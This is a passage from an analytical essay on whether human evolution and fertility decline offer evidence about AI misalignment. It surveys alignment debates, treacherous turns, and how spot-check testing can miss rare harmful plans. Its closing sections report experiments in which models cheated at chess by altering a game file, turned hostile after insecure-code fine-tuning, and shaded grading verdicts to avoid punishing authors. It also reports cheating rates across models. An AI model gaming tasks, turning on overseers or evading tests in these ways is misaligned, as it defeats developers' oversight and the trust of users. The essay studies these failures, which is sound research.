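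The calculation also assumes that some plan can succeed. If the prison is secure, $p$ is zero and Alice will never escape, no matter how long she thinks. A more realistic governor would be unsure whether the prison is secure. If there is a 50% chance that no plan can work, neither prisoner's chance of escape can rise above 50%, however long the governor waits.

The least realistic assumption is probably that nobody corrects anything. Suppose the guards have a 1% chance each day of discovering the prison's weaknesses and fixing them permanently, whatever the prisoners do. Alice's chance of escaping first is

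$$\frac{0.016}{0.016+0.01} \approx 62\%$$

and Bob's is $0.001/(0.001+0.01)$, or about 9%. His small share of planning now affects the eventual outcome a great deal, because the guards have time to act.

But this result depends on how the guards find out. Suppose they never inspect the building and can only catch prisoners in the act of plotting, with a 0.1% chance per hour. Success and discovery are then equally likely in each hour of plotting, so Alice and Bob both have a 50% chance of escape, and planning less only delays the outcome. Bob may do better than Alice, because guards who see him reading in the library for most of the day have less reason to watch him.

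Natural selection is a very slow overseer. At the pace of the earlier projections, it would take roughly 70 to 140 years to bring a low birth rate back to replacement, while couples need only a few years to have a small family. The Romanian government acted much faster, but couples who wanted small families found substitutes for legal abortion. An overseer therefore has to act quickly and block more than one way of getting around it.

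### Divergence without search

A system that never plans can still be unsafe. Barnett's network in the maze of chests and keys, for example, only follows a rule. It earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce during training, going to the nearest key is nearly always the right move. If keys later become plentiful, the network may keep collecting them even when it has no use for more.

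The network diverges from the purpose of its training without any search, but collecting keys it doesn't use is not a disaster. Barnett worried about what he called malign generalization, in which a system behaves so badly in new conditions that we would prefer it to fail completely. A commenter asked him for a realistic case without a mesa-optimizer. The commenter pointed out that the 11 September 2001 terrorists must have searched for a plan, and asked for examples of people who had been highly dangerous without searching for one.

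Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately. He was arguing at that stage that humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, so a system doesn't need to be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous. The argument works only if "mesa-optimizer" excludes anything that plans part of the time. The terrorists did plan, at least on the occasions that mattered, so they are not an example of danger without planning.

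Drivers come closer to what the commenter asked for. A drowsy driver can kill several people without planning to hurt anyone, and road accidents kill many people in total. But drivers don't learn from each other's crashes how to cause more of them, and they don't respond to crash barriers by looking for ways around them.

In January 2020 Barnett followed up with *malign generalization without internal search*, about agents that learn a separate heuristic for each kind of situation and switch between them. For example, a spacecraft that learned to land on red ground, because the landing pad was always red in training, could steer skilfully towards the wrong place. A commenter suggested another example, the death spirals in which ants follow one another in a circle. Each ant follows a simple pattern that usually helps the colony search for things, but in an unusual situation it traps them.

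These examples show that competent behaviour can go badly wrong without a planner. They are less convincing as examples of catastrophe, because the harm falls mostly on the spacecraft or the ants. The harm would be worse if the spacecraft carried people or landed on a town, but that danger comes from what people have put the system in charge of, and they could limit it by giving the system less to control.

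Abram Demski gives a more threatening example in *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers. He distinguishes selection, in which a process compares many options and picks one, from control, in which a system has a single attempt and keeps correcting its course. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It may calculate its course from a formula and a simple model of its target's movements, without comparing alternative plans. It would then have no goal under the 2019 definition, but it could still shoot down a plane.

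Even without planning, a system can overcome obstacles of a kind its designers or its training prepared it for. A mayfly flies to the asphalt and stays there, but the missile follows a pilot who tries to dodge it. Such a system will probably do worse against a new kind of obstacle. If the pilot releases flares hotter than the engine, a simple missile may chase a flare, much as a turtle hatchling crawls to a car park.

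Demski thinks a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned but wouldn't carry out an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its overseers. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident about this. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. If systems that meet a weaker definition cause similar problems, people will need stronger methods to prevent those problems.

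### What the human and animal cases add

Animals are the best evidence that a system can do badly without planning. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a dry road loses all of them, which reduces her fitness more than contraception reduces that of most couples. If we judged risk only by how much a system plans, we would wrongly rate the mayfly as perfectly safe.

But such losses stop when people remove the cue, so a fixed response is easier to correct than a plan if someone finds the cue in time.

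The cue is harder to remove when someone supplies it on purpose, as food companies do. A partial optimizer can therefore become more harmful through someone else's planning, even if it plans no more itself. We would not detect this danger by measuring how much of its behaviour it plans.

Birth control is the best human evidence for the commenter's view of Bob. Couples spend very little of their lives planning how to avoid a pregnancy, but that planning accounts for most of the gap between having about six children and having one or two. It takes little effort because a pill or an implant lets them keep enjoying sex, so they don't have to constantly resist their drives.

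Unlike Bob, who wants exactly what the prison exists to prevent, couples who use contraception want time, money or a good start for the children they have. Having fewer descendants is a side effect. A goal that is harmless in itself can therefore lead to a large divergence once somebody plans how to reach it. Anyone looking for a wish to have fewer descendants would find it in very few people and might wrongly conclude that contraception posed no threat to fitness.

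Planning can also reduce divergence, as it does when people diet or couples go through IVF. So a system that planned less would not always diverge less.

These corrective plans don't cancel out the plans that lower fitness, at least for births. In the Dutch model, fertility treatment added 0.04 children per woman, roughly a hundredth of what deliberate limits on births take away. People's plans bring them closer to high fitness only until their own goals are satisfied.

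What a system plans for therefore matters more than how much of the time it plans. If Amish farmers planned births as carefully as they plan a harvest, their share of planned behaviour would hardly rise, but their families might be much smaller. The Amish case also suggests that a partial optimizer could be fairly safe if it never planned in the area where its goals conflict with the selection criterion. But this restraint depends on a rule its followers could abandon, as some Hutterites did when they started using birth control.

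The prison governor has a similar problem with Bob, who could be spending his hour a day on a legal appeal. The governor can't find out whether he is by counting the hours or by watching him during the other 23. The governor could learn something about Carol by leaving an inner door open, with a locked gate behind it, and seeing whether she walks through. But Bob might recognize the test and stay where he is.

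## How far the human case is evidence about AI

People have used human evolution to argue about AI for more than twenty years. *Evolution*, an index of posts on LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, lists a January 2026 post in which Wei Dai returns to a version of the argument he wrote in 2003. Another member posted an attack on the argument the same day. The two sides mostly agree about how humans behave but disagree about whether training a neural network is similar enough to natural selection for that behaviour to tell us much about AI systems.

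### The case for the comparison

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) distinguished two claims that people often conflate. The modest claim is that humans regularly give up some genetic fitness for other things they value. The stronger claim is that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way we value fitness, the future would not be very good.

Most people care about children, so their goals overlap with fitness. Soares expects such an overlap to shrink as a mind gets more options. He asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved their minds to computers and left their genomes behind. If they wouldn't, the overlap could disappear, because parents would still love children who no longer carried their genes.

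The fall in births fits this pattern. South Korean women had about six births each in 1960 and now have fewer than one, though people's wishes for sex, children and status are the same. Animals that have drives but don't plan, such as mayflies, can also diverge from fitness, but only when something else changes their surroundings. People, in contrast, invented contraceptives themselves. Soares's argument therefore requires humans to plan when an important new option appears, but not all the time.

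His stronger claim is harder to support with the human case. Fitness is relative and has no upper limit, so a couple with two healthy children can have low fitness just because others have more. Most of what people want from AI is neither relative nor unlimited. A system that cared about our welfare as much as most parents care about their children might treat us very well. Soares would answer that its other goals compete with ours for the same resources, and that a powerful optimizer pushes small differences to extremes. Human parents are not evidence for either point, though both may be true.

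Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that AI systems will end up with strange preferences, whatever developers train them to prefer. They argue this from human tastes, such as the taste for ice cream, in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that they barely justify the step from human tastes to AI preferences.

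Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replies in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution only illustrates how complicated the link is between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting. He also makes the argument without evolution: training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance out to good performance in training, and current AI systems seem to contain such forces. Developers' fixes don't reach the causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

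Bensinger's version describes AI systems as a mess of local and conflicting drives, which sounds a lot like a partial optimizer. It would be no weaker if humans turned out to plan very little. But it depends on evidence about AI systems, so faults in the comparison with evolution can't refute it.

### Genomes, brains and rewards

The best-known objection comes from Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope points out that evolution adjusted genomes, not adult brains. The genome set up a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning, and the brain then learned almost everything else in one lifetime. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years,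 the time evolution takes to make one. AI training directly changes the network that will later do the work.

Pope uses the same difference to explain why human abilities grew so abruptly. When most animals die, nearly everything they have learned is lost, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, Pope calculates, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers have no comparable loss to fix, since they already spend most of their computing power on training one large network. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly, for instance if AI systems did AI research, but he sees no reason to expect the speedup to resemble human history.

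Pope also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one. The brain of a woman in Seoul today has learned in modern conditions since birth, so she and her hunter-gatherer ancestors are more like two separate training runs of the same design. Comparing them doesn't show what one trained system does when its surroundings change.

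This describes most of the fertility decline well, because people who have small families have usually grown up among small families, but it doesn't cover every case. The Efe were introduced to tobacco only recently, and some then walked for hours to get it. In Matlab, even women who were in their late twenties or older when the programme began had about half a child fewer. These adults had grown up under the old conditions and soon used a new option. They were still learning, but so is an AI agent that keeps notes or receives further training.

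Pope also argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so their brains couldn't learn to value it. Language models do have the relevant concepts. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that Claude Opus 4.5 could easily define inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that took humans thousands of years to develop. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that models learn very early, from human text, what honesty and helpfulness mean, which makes their motives more likely to form around these ideas. It concedes that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

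Humans show how large that gap can be. People have presumably had the idea of a grandchild for a very long time. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a much better guide to fitness than a taste for sugar, but selection didn't make that our main goal. One participant in a discussion of the book suggested that working out every action from such a goal may have taken our ancestors too much thought. If that is the reason, it would apply less to AI systems, which can do more thinking than an early human could.

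Pope's objection is stronger against evidence from drives than against evidence from plans. Hunger comes fairly directly from the genome, but a person has to learn to want a law degree or a good school for her daughter. Most of the missing births in rich countries result from plans that serve such learned goals, so they are evidence about how rewards and upbringing form a person's goals. Pope prefers to compare AI training to this process, and he considers the comparison less alarming. It offers some hope because, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out, the brain's built-in rewards can make cruelty and cheating feel good, whereas developers can choose what to reward.

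### Whether evolution had a target

The usual argument from humans to AI assumes that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, calls this technically incorrect shorthand. Selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, and fitness measures how strongly it does so. In the discussion that followed, Sotala gave the example that selection favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that save energy by making neither in others. The Go program AlphaGo, by contrast, was rewarded for winning throughout its training. If a developer can train a system on one consistent goal, Sotala sees less reason to expect it to end up with a different one.

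A critic replied that the important fact is that some drives leave the choice of action open, and that the number of things evolution selected for makes no difference. The drive to blink almost fully determines the action, but people have to work out almost entirely for themselves how to act on curiosity, fear of death or concern for others, and what they come up with can change very suddenly. For nearly all of history nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease, yet people eventually eradicated smallpox without evolving any new motive.

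Sotala answered that people in the distant past would easily have understood why anyone would want to destroy a disease. In his view, the motives carried over to new conditions in a recognizable form, which is a hopeful sign for AI.

The same is true of small families. An eighteenth-century farmer would understand a couple who want to give two children a good start, yet the number of births still fell by several per woman. So a motive can carry over unchanged while its effect on the selection criterion changes completely, and developers will usually care about the effect. The fact that humans plan only sometimes doesn't undermine the critic's argument, which applies to the open-ended drives that people serve by planning and not to reflexes like blinking. Those drives are behind most of the fall in births.

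### Counting people or counting shares

Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the human case is a success story. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, he says, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by clever dinosaurs or elephants. He acknowledges that this evidence is biased, because we wouldn't be here to discuss it if our species had died out that way.

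The main reply is that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that increase their share. A commenter who writes as TekhneMakre described a gene that helps its carriers a little and harms everyone in the species, carriers included. To put invented numbers on this, let $p$ be the share of carriers in a population that reproduces asexually, and let the surviving offspring per individual be

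$$w_{\text{carrier}} = 1.1\,(1-0.3p), \qquad w_{\text{other}} = 1-0.3p$$

Carriers always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, because the harm affects both equally. The gene therefore spreads from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. By then the average individual leaves 0.77 offspring, and the population shrinks by almost a quarter each generation.

Cannell objects that by this standard, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would be a perfect success if all ten carried it. He adds that selection also acts on groups and species, and those with such genes tend to die out. They do, but selection between species is much weaker than selection within them. As TekhneMakre said, anyone who decides after a search that its result was the target will never find a misaligned system.

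Relative frequency is the right measure of whether humans adopted the criterion by which they were selected, and by that measure most couples in rich countries pass up large gains. Cannell's figures are still evidence against the idea that a system with different goals must quickly ruin things by its maker's standards. People learned to farm and store grain to keep their families fed, and the human population grew enormously as a result.

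For most of that time, however, couples planned their food supply far more than the number of their children. Sexual desire, breastfeeding and marriage customs largely determined how many children they had. Cannell's record of success therefore comes mostly from a period when people mostly left births unplanned, as the Amish still do. It is weak evidence about what happens once people plan births. An AI system might likewise serve its developers well for years because nobody had yet given it a choice in which its goals and theirs conflict.

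### Short videos and missing births

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026), the pseudonymous writer peralice accepts that a selection process can produce a creature whose goals differ from the selection criterion, but thinks evolution can't teach us anything stronger than that.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people may want to pass on some of their traits, but not their genes specifically. Peralice replies that a gene, in the sense that matters to selection, is a heritable unit, whatever molecule encodes it. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would not be any fitter. On this view, passing on traits is passing on genes. Most people want a future with many people like themselves, so Peralice concludes that they are fairly well aligned with evolution.

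The point about molecules is correct, and it weakens Soares's question about children who leave their genomes behind, because such children might keep their parents' traits. But wanting people like oneself to exist differs from wanting one's own traits to become more common than other people's. A neighbour's four children may satisfy the first wish while reducing one's relative fitness. Couples with spare frozen embryos could pass on their traits with little effort or expense by donating them, but only about a fifth of those surveyed expected to give embryos to another couple.

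Peralice then questions how much of the remaining misalignment comes from people's goals. Few people who spend hours watching short videos would say it serves any of their goals. Behaviour like this, which isn't directed at a goal, might account for most of the remaining misalignment. In that case, our conscious goals would be closer to fitness than our behaviour is, and the human case would mainly be a warning about bad habits.

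This is plausible if we count hours, since someone who watches short videos for two hours a day spends 730 hours a year on them, while getting a contraceptive implant takes an afternoon. But it probably isn't true of births. Deliberately limiting family size prevents about three to five births per woman in rich countries. If short videos reduced births by as much as obesity seems to, they would prevent 0.1 to 0.3 births per woman, at most a tenth as many.

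The effect could be larger if screens keep young people from meeting partners. In the recalculated figures for South Korea, time spent unmarried accounts for 31% of the reduction in births, and some of those who remain single have surely drifted into it without deciding anything. Even if half of them had, drift would account for about 15% of the reduction. Contraception and abortion account for another 67%, and people mostly use them on purpose, for goals they can readily name. People's goals therefore explain more of the gap in births than their idle habits do. The same is true of the chances people ignore, such as sperm donation, because they lack a wish to spread their genes.

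Peralice also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, since our other interests helped build an industrial civilization that feeds billions. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this. The commenter added that we can measure births, and that by this measure humans do far better than chance but far worse than the best possible. Peralice agreed that the suggestion about population was the most speculative part of the post.

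The post's best argument is that direct evidence about a case, once available, is better than a guess based on other cases. If most wars kill fewer than a million people, that is a reasonable first guess about the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate deaths that way in a war already under way, when people can count them. Peralice thinks AI has reached the stage where even poor evidence about real systems is better than an analogy. This argument holds however much humans plan. However, evidence about real systems applies only to those systems, and they change quickly. Peralice cites chatbots as proof that a system can converse intelligently with hardly any goal-directed behaviour, but that observation is less useful now that many AI systems work as agents on long tasks.

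### Dogs, hens and tigers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because developers can shape it deliberately. He thinks that if breeders selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them then took over the breeding and ran it carefully, he thinks it might not fail until people were far more capable than they are today.

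Dogs offer some support. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reports that they have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. According to the post, these traits would probably not be enough in a superintelligent dog, which might replace us with owners who played with it more.

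Breeding also goes wrong, and Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) mentions two cases. Selecting insects for small group size produced insects that ate one another's larvae. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. The hen case also shows that breeders can correct a mistake once they notice it. William Muir selected whole cages of hens by their combined results and reported in 1996 that the yearly death rate in the cages fell from 68% to about 9% within two generations.

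Breeders could see dead hens, but some faults go unseen. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrated this with tigers. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to spot even though they look bright orange to us. Developers may have similar blind spots, and training wouldn't constrain a system wherever they don't look. A character in Davis's dialogue offers a partial answer. Natural selection gives very sparse feedback, but developers can train a network on billions of examples of what they want, and networks tend to learn simple patterns that also hold for new cases.

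Whether humans are full or partial optimizers makes little difference to these arguments, but it matters that dogs plan so little. A dog can't work out what its breeder is selecting for, or pursue a long project that its breeder would dislike. Dogs' record of friendliness is therefore encouraging evidence about the unplanned part of an AI system's behaviour. Christiano's prediction that humans bred for friendliness would be friendly is untested, because nobody has bred a creature that plans as well as we do.

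### What developers can test

The philosopher William MacAskill made similar points in his criticism of the book. Developers are trying to build AI systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar environments, while evolution had no comparable aim of producing creatures that would maximize fitness in them. Developers can observe a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in detail, examine its internal workings to a limited extent, and train it not to seek power, whereas evolution often favoured power-seeking.

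Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the argument's structure. On his reading, the book uses evolution only to show that training has a complicated effect on preferences. It then claims separately that some of the complications are hard to notice and repair. Some might appear only after a system has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other systems. MacAskill's list doesn't address those. Another participant thought very few readers would take the book that way, and that the book did not carefully separate one training run from the whole development process.

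Gillen's reading makes for a better argument, though it may not be what most readers find in the book. It makes the argument depend on whether developers will find the important faults in time, rather than on evolution. Bensinger compares the problem to testing a general's loyalty. Giving him one new soldier a day doesn't help much, because his behaviour while he is too weak for a coup is a poor guide to what he will do when he could succeed. In the same exchange, MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, and asks how anyone can be confident that all the work people could do beforehand, with help from weaker AI systems, will fall short.

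The fact that humans are partial optimizers matters most for testing AI systems. Spot checks of people's ordinary days would almost never find anyone choosing a contraceptive, and tests that sample an AI system's ordinary work can miss rare harmful plans in the same way. Suppose a system makes a harmful plan in one situation out of 10,000, and developers test it in 5,000 situations chosen at random. The chance that they never see the harmful plan is $(1-0.0001)^{5000}$, or about 61%. Developers can do much better by deliberately looking for the dangerous situations, as MacAskill says, provided they can guess what those situations are.

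### Planned and habitual failures in AI models

In recent experiments, AI models have departed from what people wanted, both with and without an apparent plan. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research described a clear case of planning in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). They told models to win at chess against a much stronger program and gave the models access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing before it acts, tried to cheat in 37% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, then altered the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

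GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. This suggests that planning helped the other models find a way to cheat. The models pursued the goal in their instructions in a way the researchers presumably didn't want, so none of them needed a strange goal to cheat. However, a model's written reasoning may not fully explain what it does.

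In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, did not behave this way.

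Telling a stranger about such a wish is a poor way to fulfil it. The model seems to have picked up a general manner from narrow training, without comparing the consequences of its answers. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that people don't usually change character so drastically after a few rewards. If so, nobody would have expected this result from looking at evolution or human learning.

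A test by Anthropic is harder to classify. As Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes it, models graded transcripts after learning that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author punished. About 74% of their verdicts were positive, compared with 3% when positive verdicts led to punishment instead. The reviewer takes this as a hint that models are starting to want things. Both versions mentioned punishment, so the models had to connect each verdict with its result rather than just react to the word. But they may have done so through a habit of leniency learned from human writing, with very little weighing of alternatives.

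Current models also vary widely in how often they cheat. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

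The highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is nearly eighty times the lowest, although all these companies train their models in broadly similar ways. That is good evidence that developers have some control over the outcome, and it favours Christiano's comparison with breeding. But even at the 0.8% rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs, if the runs were independent. The rates also don't distinguish shortcuts taken out of habit from carefully planned fraud, although developers can probably stop habitual shortcuts much more easily.
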